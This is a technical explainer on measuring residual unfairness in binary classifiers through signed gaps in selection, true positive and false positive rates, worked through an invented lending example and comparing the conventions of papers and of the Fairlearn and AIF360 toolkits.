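# Measuring residual unfairness in classifiers: signed gaps between groups and the tolerance placed on them

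## Groups, decisions and rates: what parity asks for

A binary classifier is a rule that turns information about a case into one of two decisions. Lenders use such rules to approve or refuse loans, and American judges use risk scores when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. When the cases are people, a classifier can reach one decision more often for one group, such as men, than for another. Researchers in group fairness, a part of machine learning and statistics, compare these frequencies. Their best-known criteria, called parity conditions, each require one rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal across groups. If a classifier doesn't meet a parity condition, a difference between the groups remains, and people have to measure it before they can judge or limit it.

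### A lender and two groups

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) describe the problem with four variables in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. In lending, one of their examples, X is a person's ordinary features, such as income and education. A is the person's group, either 1 or 0. Y is the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A decision of 1 is called a positive decision.

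A "positive" decision can be unwelcome to the person it affects. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies pretrial detention, where Y = 1 marks a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and the positive decision is to detain that person. The textbook chapter *Classification* warns that when the task is to find high-risk people, analysts often label the bad outcome as the positive one. This swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative, and is a common source of confusion.

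The set-up also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome, though in practice it often does. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may give the student extra help and so make the prediction false. For the lender, the assumption means that each applicant's Y is already fixed when the application arrives, including the Y of refused applicants, whose repayment nobody will ever observe.

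In this invented example, a lender handles 1,500 applications, 1,000 from group 1 and 500 from group 0, and we know the true outcome for every applicant.

| Group 1 | Approved (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

| Group 0 | Approved (Ŷ = 1) | Refused (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
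| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| Total | 185 | 315 | 500 |

Four rates summarise each table. Below, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) means the probability of a positive decision among members of group a.

- The base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group who would repay: 600/1,000 = 0.60 in group 1 and 200/500 = 0.40 in group 0.
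- The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), is the share of the group who get the loan: 560/1,000 = 0.56 in group 1 and 185/500 = 0.37 in group 0.
- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1), is the share who get the loan among those who would repay: 480/600 = 0.80 in group 1 and 140/200 = 0.70 in group 0.
- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0), is the share who get the loan among those who would default: 80/400 = 0.20 in group 1 and 45/300 = 0.15 in group 0.

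The base rate describes the applicants, and the lender cannot alter it by deciding differently. The other three rates depend on the lender's decisions.

Overall accuracy hides most of the difference between the groups. The lender makes 200 mistakes in group 1 (120 refused repayers and 80 approved defaulters) and 105 in group 0, for error rates of 20% and 21%. But an applicant who would repay has a 20% chance of refusal in group 1 and a 30% chance in group 0.

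### The most accurate classifier

Suppose the lender only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Let η_a(x) be the probability that an applicant in group a with features x would repay. Approving this applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η_a(x), and refusing is a mistake with probability η_a(x), so approval is less likely to be wrong exactly when η_a(x) > 1/2. Because this holds for each applicant, the rule "approve if η_a(x) > 1/2" has the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. Statisticians call this rule the Bayes-optimal classifier. If η_a(x) = 1/2, both decisions are equally likely to be wrong, and the lender may choose either.

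Even this rule makes mistakes, since an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying still has a 10% chance of not repaying. No classifier can have an error rate below the average, over all applicants, of the smaller of η and 1 − η. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start from this minimum when they estimate how low the error rate can go under a fairness condition. A real lender has to estimate η from past loans, so the rule serves more as a benchmark than as a method the lender can apply directly.

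The cut-off of one half comes from treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) gives the cut-off for unequal costs:

t = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

Here c₁₀ is the cost of approving someone who defaults, c₀₁ is the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid, and c₀₀ and c₁₁ are the costs of a correct refusal and a correct approval. *Classification* gives a credit-scoring example in which a default costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. With c₁₀ = 6, c₁₁ = −1 (a gain is a negative cost) and the other two at zero, the lender should approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 6/7, or about 86%.

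A randomized classifier assigns each applicant a probability f(x, a) of a positive decision, so an applicant with f(x, a) = 0.3 has a 30% chance of getting the loan. An ordinary yes-or-no rule is the special case in which f is always 0 or 1.

Whether or not the costs are equal, the unconstrained rule applies one cut-off to everybody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this satisfies one serious idea of equality, since it holds all individuals to the same standard. But it does not produce equal rates. If a larger share of group 1 than of group 0 lies above the cut-off, a larger share of group 1 gets the loan. When base rates differ, the error rates of the most accurate rule will generally differ too.

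Removing A from the inputs does not solve the problem either, because other features carry much of the same information. A single website visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history can be enough to predict it well. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a risk score called COMPAS that did not take race as an input. Among defendants there who did not reoffend, black defendants were still more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. The parity criteria therefore apply to a classifier's decisions, whatever its inputs.

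### Four parity criteria

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Zeng and colleagues trace parity to Calders and colleagues, who in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) looked for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. They were concerned with training data produced by a biased decision process, since a model trained on it in the ordinary way would repeat the bias. The lender fails the test because its approval rates are 0.56 in group 1 and 0.37 in group 0. Parity requires the two rates to be equal but doesn't set their level, so the lender could pass by cutting approvals in group 1 from 560 to 370, by raising approvals in group 0 from 185 to 280, or by using a rate in between for both groups. If it raised approvals in group 0 to 280, at least 35 of the 95 extra loans would go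 to people who default, because only 60 of the people it refused there would repay.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could comply while selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, for example by approving 280 members of group 0 by lottery. Second, parity rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 600 people in group 1 and 200 in group 0, and the resulting selection rates of 0.60 and 0.40 would violate parity.

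Their alternative, equality of opportunity, compares only people whose true outcome is 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)

In lending, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The lender could comply by approving 160 of the 200 repayers in group 0 instead of 140, or 420 of the 600 in group 1 instead of 480. The requirement does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

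Predictive equality, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues define, places the same condition on people whose true outcome is 0:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

The lender would have to cut its loans to defaulters in group 1 from 80 to 60, or raise them in group 0 from 45 to 60. The second option looks odd, because nobody would normally press a bank to make more bad loans for fairness. The point of the criterion is easier to see in the courts, where a false positive is a person jailed without having been a danger. The criterion requires that harmless defendants of every race be jailed at the same rate.

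Equalized odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. If the lender left its decisions for group 1 unchanged, it would have to approve 160 repayers and 60 defaulters in group 0. That makes 220 approvals, a selection rate of 0.44, and demographic parity would still fail. Moving the cut-off for group 0 changes both rates at once, and there may be no single cut-off that gives a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a randomized classifier that has two cut-offs. The lender approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves those in between with a set probability. If the scores vary smoothly, equality of opportunity needs only a separate cut-off for each group, with no randomization.

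A lender with perfect foresight meets the last three criteria, with true positive rates of 1 and false positive rates of 0 in both groups. A lender that approves everybody, or nobody, meets all four. Parity therefore constrains a decision rule but cannot be the lender's only aim. The three criteria that use Y also depend on Y being a sound measure. If the recorded outcome reflects past injustice, equal rates with respect to it do little good.

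Predictive equality is easy to confuse with predictive parity, which *FairBED* (2026) defines as equal precision across groups. The lender's precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 480/560, or about 0.86, in group 1 and 140/185, or about 0.76, in group 0. Predictive equality instead compares false positive rates, the share of defaulters who were approved.

Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, found close forerunners of these criteria in research on educational and employment tests, which grew quickly after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Richard Darlington mentioned in passing the condition that test scores have zero correlation with group membership, which is recognisably demographic parity. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal true negative rates, which amount to equal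 false positive rates, and also the combination of equal true positive and true negative rates now called equalized odds. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that this work largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, in part because nobody could say when one criterion should take precedence over another.

### What the tables can settle

All four criteria depend only on A, Y and Ŷ, so the eight counts in the lender's two tables determine whether each is met. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, and they construct two imaginary populations to show the limits of these criteria. In one, the best predictor of repayment relies on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language a person speaks at home. In the other, it relies on something like income, which itself determines the chance of repayment. The two cases seem morally different, and many people would call only the first profiling.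 But Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both populations, and no test that uses only those quantities can tell them apart. A failure of parity is therefore evidence that rates differ, but finding the reason requires other information.

Within those limits, each criterion is either met or not met. When the lender approves 560 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1, demographic parity holds only if it approves exactly 280 of the 500 in group 0. Parity fails at both 279 and 185, and the criterion does not distinguish between the two, although an applicant, a regulator or the lender would want to know which it was. Zeng and colleagues measure the gap by subtracting one side of each parity equation from the other.

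## The signed gap: why a difference, and why it keeps its sign

Take any rate that a parity condition would equalise, and write r₁ for its value in group 1 and r₀ for its value in group 0. The signed gap is

gap = r₁ − r₀

The signed gap lies between −1 and 1 and equals 0 under exact parity. The lender's selection rates are 0.56 for group 1 and 0.37 for group 0, so its selection gap is +0.19. For every 100 applicants from each group, 19 more get a loan in group 1 than in group 0.

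One advantage of a plain difference is that each decision changes it by a fixed amount. An extra approval in group 1 raises the lender's gap by 1/1,000, and an extra approval in group 0 lowers it by 1/500, however many loans the lender has already made. Zeng and colleagues call a measure with this property linear, and their method for finding the most accurate classifier under a limit on disparity relies on this linearity.

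### Neighbouring measures

The absolute value |r₁ − r₀| keeps the size of the gap and drops its direction. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) scores classifiers this way, so the lender would get 0.19 whichever group it favoured. The ratio r₀/r₁ is 0.37/0.56, or about 0.66, so an applicant from group 0 is about two-thirds as likely to get a loan as one from group 1.

A group's rate can also be compared with that of the whole population. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) does this because it studies people who fall into many groups at once, such as combinations of race and gender, with no natural pair to compare. It subtracts the group's rate from the population's. The lender approves 745 of its 1,500 applicants, a rate of 0.497, so the deviation is −0.063 for group 1 and +0.127 for group 0. Both are smaller in size than the gap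 of 0.19 because each group's members also count towards the population rate. With two groups, the size of one group's deviation is the gap multiplied by the other group's share of the population (0.19 × 2/3 for group 0). This lender would therefore meet a limit of 0.15 on deviations but not the same limit on the gap.

Some researchers compare whole distributions and ignore cut-offs altogether. Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, use the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions P₀ and P₁:

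Δ(P₀, P₁) = ½ ∫ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)| dx

They apply it to the transformed features that a classifier receives, but the formula also works for scores. Like the absolute value, the distance has no sign. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. It is also the largest absolute selection gap that any decision rule using only x could produce, so a small distance guarantees a small gap under any such rule. A large distance doesn't imply a large gap. Suppose half of group 1 has a score of 0.45 and half has 0.55, while half of group 0 has 0.05 and half has 0.95. With a cut-off of 0.5, both groups have a selection rate of 0.5, so the gap is zero even though the distance is 1.

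### What the sign adds

When a positive decision is welcome, the sign shows which group is favoured, so the lender's +0.19 means that the lender favours group 1. If the positive decision is to detain a defendant, the same +0.19 means that judges jail members of group 1 more often. Interpreting the sign therefore requires knowing what a positive decision is.

The sign also shows when a correction has gone too far. Suppose the lender tries to close its gap by raising approvals in group 0 from 185 to 330, which raises that group's selection rate to 0.66 and changes the gap to −0.10. The absolute value has fallen from 0.19 to 0.10, so an analyst who saw only absolute values might recommend more of the same correction, which would widen the gap.

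A regulator worried only about discrimination against group 0 can set a one-sided limit, such as r₁ − r₀ ≤ 0.05. The lender with a gap of −0.10 meets this limit but fails the two-sided limit |r₁ − r₀| ≤ 0.05. The one-sided limit permits any amount of favour towards group 0, so it needs its own justification.

Finally, the sign tells anyone correcting a classifier which way to move. For the selection gap, Zeng and colleagues consider rules with one adjustable number t. If p₁ and p₀ are the two groups' shares of the population, the cut-offs on the probability of repayment are

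group 1: ½ + t/(2p₁)

group 0: ½ − t/(2p₀)

Two-thirds of the lender's applicants belong to group 1, so t = 0.1 raises the cut-off for group 1 from 0.5 to 0.575 and lowers it for group 0 to 0.35. A negative t does the opposite. Zeng and colleagues prove that the signed gap never rises as t rises, so the right t is positive if the starting gap is above the tolerance and negative if it is below minus the tolerance.

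Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, use the same property to find t by binary search, which halves the range of candidates at each step. The number of times they must compute the gap therefore grows only with log n, where n is the number of people in the data. This search would not work with the absolute gap alone, because the absolute gap falls to zero and then rises again, so a value of 0.10 could occur on either side of the point where it reaches zero.

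### A limit on the gap or on its size

Zeng and colleagues treat the sign inconsistently in the February 2024 version of their paper. They say a generic disparity measure takes values in [0, 1], although their formulas can give anything from −1 to 1. Their definition of the best classifier under a tolerance δ limits the absolute value, |Dis(f)| ≤ δ, where Dis(f) is the gap of classifier f. But they limit the signed value, Dis(f) ≤ δ, when they restate the problem to solve it and when they define the lowest error rate reachable at each δ. They also rank classifiers by error rate and signed gap, with smaller values better. Taken literally, this ranks a gap of −0.5 above a gap of 0 at the same error rate.

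The signed and absolute limits give the same answer if the most accurate classifier favours group 1. Suppose its gap is +0.19 and δ is 0.05. Reducing the gap only to 0.05 meets the signed limit with the least loss of accuracy, since reducing it further can only lower accuracy. A classifier with a gap of 0.05 also meets the absolute limit.

Swapping the group labels gives the same classifier a gap of −0.19. It then meets the signed limit without any change to its decisions, so fairness appears to require no loss of accuracy at any δ. The absolute limit still requires a correction. Readers can use the signed formulas safely if they first label the groups so that the most accurate classifier favours group 1. Sakata and Fukuchi avoid the problem by defining a signed gap but using its absolute value in both the tolerance and their ranking of classifiers.

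### Which rate comes first

The order of subtraction is a convention that varies between papers. In *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes label the minority, which they assume to be the unfavoured group, as 0 and the usually favoured group as 1. They subtract group 1's rate from group 0's, the reverse of Zeng and colleagues' order.

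Two widely used open-source toolkits also disagree on whether to keep the sign. Fairlearn's `difference` method subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest, so the result is never negative. Its `ratio` method divides the lowest rate by the highest, so the result never exceeds 1. With the `to_overall` option, `difference` compares each group's rate with the rate for the whole population and returns the largest absolute difference. None of these results shows which group has the higher rate, so the user has to check the separate group rates under `by_group`.

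IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) keeps the sign in most of its difference measures. The user names a privileged and an unprivileged group, and the software subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's. A negative selection gap therefore means that the unprivileged group receives positive decisions at a lower rate. The ratio divides the rates in the same order and can exceed 1. In AIF360's scikit-learn-style function for the selection gap, the group labelled 1 is privileged by default, so the function returns group 0's rate minus group 1's. Some functions drop the sign. The one for equalized odds, for example, returns the greater of two absolute differences.

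For the lender, whose rates never change, these conventions give the following numbers.

| Convention | What it subtracts | Result for the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | group 1 − group 0 | +0.19 |
| del Barrio and colleagues | group 0 − group 1 | −0.19 |
| Yang and colleagues | population − group | −0.063 (group 1), +0.127 (group 0) |
| Fairlearn, default | highest − lowest | 0.19 |
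| Fairlearn, `to_overall` | largest absolute difference from the population | 0.127 |
| AIF360, group 1 privileged | unprivileged − privileged | −0.19 |

If the user instead declares group 0 privileged, AIF360 gives +0.19, and its ratio changes from 0.66 to 1.51. A published gap of −0.19 is therefore ambiguous unless its author states the order of subtraction.

### Difference or ratio

A difference and a ratio can rank the same two cases in opposite orders. Each ratio in this table is the smaller rate divided by the larger.

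| Approval rates | Difference | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of refusal rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% and 1% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 90% and 75% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 56% and 37% (the lender) | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The difference between approval rates of 90% and 75% is fifteen times as large as the difference between 2% and 1%. The second case is much worse when measured by the ratio of approval rates, because applicants in one group are half as likely to be approved as those in the other.

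*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for the ratio over the difference, which it says ignores the baseline and so penalises disparities too lightly when rates are low. Epidemiologists call the same ratio relative risk and use it to measure disproportionate harm. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) says that a ratio also lets us compare two models whose rates are on different scales. If one model approves 2% and 1% of the two groups and another approves 80% and 40%, the first looks far fairer by difference (1 percentage point against 40), although both models approve one group at half the rate of the other. The ratio also fits the American four-fifths rule for employment, which divides one group's selection rate by another's.

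A limit on the difference gives weak protection when rates are low. A tolerance of 0.05, for example, would accept a lender that approves 5% of one group and nobody in the other. A limit on the ratio gives more protection here, and it also limits the difference. If the lower rate must be at least 0.8 of the higher one, the two can't be more than 0.2 apart. A tolerance on the difference doesn't guarantee a minimum ratio unless the rates also have a minimum.

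Still, the choice between a difference and a ratio depends partly on what people want to count. With 1,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 2% and 1% mean 10 more approvals in one group than in the other, while rates of 90% and 75% mean 150 more. The second pair is less unequal as a ratio, but someone who cares about how many people the disparity affects has reason to prefer the difference.

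A change can make a classifier fairer as measured by the difference but less fair as measured by the ratio. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 10% of qualified applicants in one group and 20% in another, and a better classifier cuts these rates to 2% and 8%. The difference falls from 0.10 to 0.06, but the second group's relative risk rises from 2 to 4. *No-Free-Fairness* treats the ratio's sensitivity to such cases as an advantage, because the first group gained proportionally more. Members of the second group might reasonably reply that their risk fell by 12 percentage points and the first group's by only 8.

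The ratio has a further problem, which the last column of the table shows. Relabelling approvals as refusals replaces each rate r with 1 − r, and the difference only changes sign:

(1 − r₁) − (1 − r₀) = −(r₁ − r₀)

The ratio of the smaller rate to the larger depends on whether we count approvals or refusals, even though the decisions are the same. If the approval rates are 90% and 75%, the refusal rates are 10% and 25%, and the ratio moves from 0.83 to 0.40. If the approval rates are 2% and 1%, the refusal rates are 98% and 99%, and an apparently severe disparity almost vanishes. Anyone who uses a ratio therefore has to choose which outcome to count, and the choice is not always obvious. A bank might naturally count approvals, while a refused applicant thinks about refusals.

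Yang and colleagues handle this by computing each measure for both the classifier and its reverse, which approves whoever the original refuses, and taking the worse result. For differences, this just gives the absolute value. For ratios, it can change which of two cases looks worse. If we apply it directly to the two groups' rates, the 90% and 75% case scores 0.40 and the 2% and 1% case scores 0.50, so the first case is now the worse one, as it is when measured by the difference. Yang and colleagues also show that a limit on the ratio can take a linear form, as a limit on the difference does. For instance, r₀/r₁ ≥ 0.8 is the same as r₀ − 0.8r₁ ≥ 0. Mathematical convenience is therefore a weaker reason to prefer differences than it first appears. The better reasons are that a difference can be read as a number of people and that its size does not depend on which decision is called positive.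 However, a tolerance on the difference that suits a lender approving half its applicants may be far too loose for one approving 2%.

### Gaps that cancel

A gap measured across the whole lender can hide gaps at individual branches. Suppose the lender has two branches, and each group's applicants split evenly between them.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North branch | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
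| South branch | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Both branches | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The total gap is the average of the two branch gaps, which cancel because they have opposite signs. Taking the absolute value of the total does not help, since the total is already zero. Computing the gap inside each branch first avoids the cancellation. An analyst who wants a single number can then average the absolute values, which gives 0.10, or report the largest one. Gaps in different rates can also cancel when averaged, but that is a separate problem.

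When the groups use the branches in different proportions, there can also be a total gap even though neither branch has one. Suppose one branch approves 80% of applicants from each group and the other approves 20% from each. If three-quarters of group 1 apply at the first branch and three-quarters of group 0 at the second, the overall approval rates are 0.65 for group 1 and 0.35 for group 0, a total gap of 0.30.

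Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* illustrates this with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Overall, men were more likely than women to get a place. But women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and of 85 departments, only four showed a bias against women and six showed one against men. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole changes when the parts are examined separately. For such cases, Fairlearn lets the user name "control features", such as the branch or department, and computes a separate gap for each value of the feature.

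The total gap can be a fairer measure than the separate gaps. If the lender had placed its strict branch in the district where most of group 0 lives, the total gap of 0.30 would be more relevant, and the zero gaps within the branches would hide the problem. Estimates for smaller subgroups are also less certain, so searching through many of them will turn up some large gaps by chance.

### Levelling down

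The lender could reach demographic parity by cutting approvals in group 1 from 560 to 370. No one else in group 0 would get a loan, and at least 110 of the 190 people who lost one would have repaid it, because only 80 of the original approvals in group 1 went to people who would default. A tolerance does not prevent this, since with δ = 0.05 the lender could comply by withdrawing 140 approvals from group 1 and adding none in group 0.

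Philosophers call this levelling down, and they have long used it as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply the objection to classifiers. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses a larger share of future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers first change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans, and the designers continue until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. If they then want to close the remaining gap in true positive rates, they can change some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". The system then misses more cancers among white patients, and Black patients gain nothing.

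Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why ordinary methods tend towards such results. Parity does not specify the common rate, so the method selects the one that reduces accuracy least. Changing the decisions about which the classifier is least confident does the least harm to accuracy, and both groups contain some of these. The method therefore raises the lower rate and cuts the higher one. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing decisions about which the classifier is more confident, which would reduce accuracy more.

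Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example under three parity constraints and an AIF360 example that reweights the training data. In each case the gap narrowed because one group's rate rose and the other's fell. These runs are weaker evidence than the cancer example because the disadvantaged group did gain, and Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the runs don't show whether the other group's loss was necessary. They also cite Zietlow and others, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate in every group.

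Their alternative is a minimum rate for each group. If the lender had to approve at least half of each group, it would raise approvals in group 0 from 185 to 250 and could leave group 1 unchanged, with a gap of 0.06 remaining. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) requires both equality and a minimum rate for each group. If the minimum for group 1 is its present rate of 0.56, the lender can reach parity only by approving more people in group 0.

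*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends the comparison between groups. It argues that a theory of justice describes how benefits should be distributed among individuals, and a group criterion tests whether the inevitable departures from that ideal fall more heavily on one group. A lender that refuses nearly everybody may pass the group test and still be a bad lender for other reasons. The paper accepts that enforcing equality risks levelling down, but it points out that a minimum rate of 90% would allow one group to reach 90% and the other 100%, even if that difference reflected an injustice.

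Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept the gap as a diagnostic tool. They call it a helpful warning that a system treats groups differently, but object to using it as the target when choosing a system. They object partly because a single figure for the gap hides whose rate went up and whose went down. Keeping the sign doesn't solve this, since a gap of zero has no sign. Publishing both groups' rates beside the gap, before and after any correction, makes the changes visible. The lender's rates start at 0.56 and 0.37, and a reader who sees them end at 0.37 and 0.37 knows that the lender closed the gap by refusing more people.

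## Demographic disparity, disparity of opportunity and predictive disparity

Zeng and colleagues measure three signed gaps. Demographic disparity (DD) is the gap in the selection rate, disparity of opportunity (DO) is the gap in the true positive rate, and predictive disparity (PD) is the gap in the false positive rate.

DD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

DO = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1)

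PD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

For the lender, DD is 0.56 − 0.37 = +0.19, DO is 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10 and PD is 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05. Each is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive decisions, measured among all applicants for DD, only those who would repay for DO, and only those who would default for PD.

### Demographic disparity

DD addresses the complaint that members of one group get loans less often than members of the other. Anyone with the decisions and group labels can check this without knowing who would have repaid. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, consider DD especially relevant when people want the positive decision and reliable outcome data are hard to obtain, as in employment and credit. An employer who hires 10% of the men and 5% of the women who apply will never learn how the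 rejected candidates would have performed, but can still compute a DD of 0.05.

DD misleads when the groups differ in the actual outcome. A lender with perfect foresight would make no mistakes, but its DD would equal the difference in base rates, +0.20. The real lender makes 305 mistakes and has a slightly smaller DD of +0.19. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give the example of predicting physical strength. If men and women had to receive the prediction "strong" at the same rate, the predictions could be too inaccurate to use.

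DD can also be zero when a classifier treats two groups very unequally. Yeom and Tschantz imagine a classifier that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other. If half of each group would repay, half of each group gets a loan and DD is zero. But in the second group, the lender gives loans only to people who will default and refuses everyone who would repay. DO and PD both have an absolute value of 1, the largest possible.

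### Disparity of opportunity

DO corresponds to the complaint of a creditworthy applicant who would have had a better chance of a loan in the other group. If the lender had refused repayers in group 0 at group 1's rate, it would have refused 40 of them instead of 60, so 20 creditworthy people were refused a loan because of the gap.

This measure suits cases where false negatives do the most damage and the outcome is reasonably certain. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of healthcare, where a false negative is a missed diagnosis. If doctors' screening finds 80% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, DO is 0.10 even if the disease is much rarer in one of them.

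A perfect classifier has a disparity of opportunity (DO) of zero, and Hardt and colleagues point out that equality of opportunity is generally easier to satisfy as a classifier becomes more accurate. A lender whose classifier has a large DO therefore has a reason to collect better information about applicants.

DO does not measure how the lender treats applicants who would default. Suppose the lender approves 80% of repayers in each group, every defaulter in group 1 and no defaulter in group 0. DO is zero, but the selection rates are 0.88 in group 1 and 0.32 in group 0, so DD is +0.56.

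### Predictive disparity

In lending, it is hard to say which group a nonzero PD disadvantages. If a loan benefits even a borrower who defaults, a PD of +0.05 disadvantages group 0. But Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that borrowers who default pay fees and penalties and find it harder to get credit later. On this view, the same PD disadvantages group 1, because its members get more of the loans that leave borrowers worse off.

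PD is a more natural measure when a false positive plainly harms someone, as it does in the courts. Journalists at ProPublica compared false positive rates in their 2016 investigation of the risk score COMPAS.

The false positive rate can change even when the same people get positive decisions. Suppose the lender persuades 134 more people from group 1 to apply, all of whom would default, and refuses them all. The same 80 defaulters get loans, but out of 534 defaulting applicants instead of 400, so the group's rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and PD falls to about zero. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a thesis on software for human resources, warns that false positive rates can be manipulated.

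### When the positive decision is a harm

The same three gaps mean different things in pretrial detention, where Y = 1 marks a dangerous defendant and the positive decision is to detain.

| Gap above zero | Lending | Detention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DD | Group 1 gets loans more often | Judges detain members of group 1 more often |
| DO | Repayers in group 1 get loans more often | Judges detain dangerous defendants more often in group 1 |
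| PD | Defaulters in group 1 get loans more often | Judges detain harmless defendants more often in group 1 |

The main complaint about mistaken refusals in lending appears in DO, whereas the main complaint about mistaken imprisonment in detention appears in PD. DO can still matter in detention because it can affect defendants' neighbours. A dangerous defendant in group 1 has weak grounds to object to being detained, but the neighbours of a dangerous defendant in group 0 have better grounds to object to a release. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so a defendant's own community gets most of the benefit of detention. If judges detain fewer of the dangerous defendants in group 0, their community may get less protection.

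An analyst can also code the same problem the other way round. If the lender records default as Y = 1 and refusal as Ŷ = 1, the new true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom it refuses, which is 1 minus the old false positive rate. The new false positive rate is likewise 1 minus the old true positive rate. The gaps therefore change as follows:

new DD = −DD

new DO = −PD

new PD = −DO

The lender's values become −0.19, −0.05 and −0.10, although it has not changed any decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel code a refused loan as 1, so they describe Hardt and colleagues' equality of opportunity as equal false positive rates. Under either coding, it requires that creditworthy people in both groups face the same risk of refusal.

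### Other names for the same gaps

Papers and software use many names for these measures.

| Gap | Other names |
| --- | --- |
| DD | difference of demographic parity (DDP), demographic parity difference (DPD), statistical parity difference, mean difference |
| DO | equal opportunity difference, difference of equality of opportunity (DEO) |
| PD | false positive rate difference, difference in predictive equality |

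Papers that use the same abbreviation can give the gap opposite signs. The lender's DDP would be +0.19 under Sakata and Fukuchi's definition but −0.19 under that of *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020), which subtracts in the reverse order. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the difference in true negative rates, here the shares of defaulters whom the lender refuses. This difference has the same absolute value as PD but the opposite sign.

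DEO is the most troublesome abbreviation because it has two meanings. Padh and colleagues use it for the difference in equality of opportunity, which is DO with the order of subtraction reversed. Other authors use it for the difference in equalized odds, which also covers false positive rates. EO is also ambiguous. Ceccon and colleagues use EO for the gap in true positive rates and ΔEO for the change in that gap between two training sets, while in *Designing for Ethical AI* ΔEO means the equalized odds difference.

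For this lender, both meanings of DEO give a size of 0.10 if the equalized odds difference is defined as the larger of the two absolute gaps (0.10 and 0.05), as in AIF360. If the false positive gap were 0.30, DEO would be 0.30 under equalized odds but still 0.10 under equality of opportunity.

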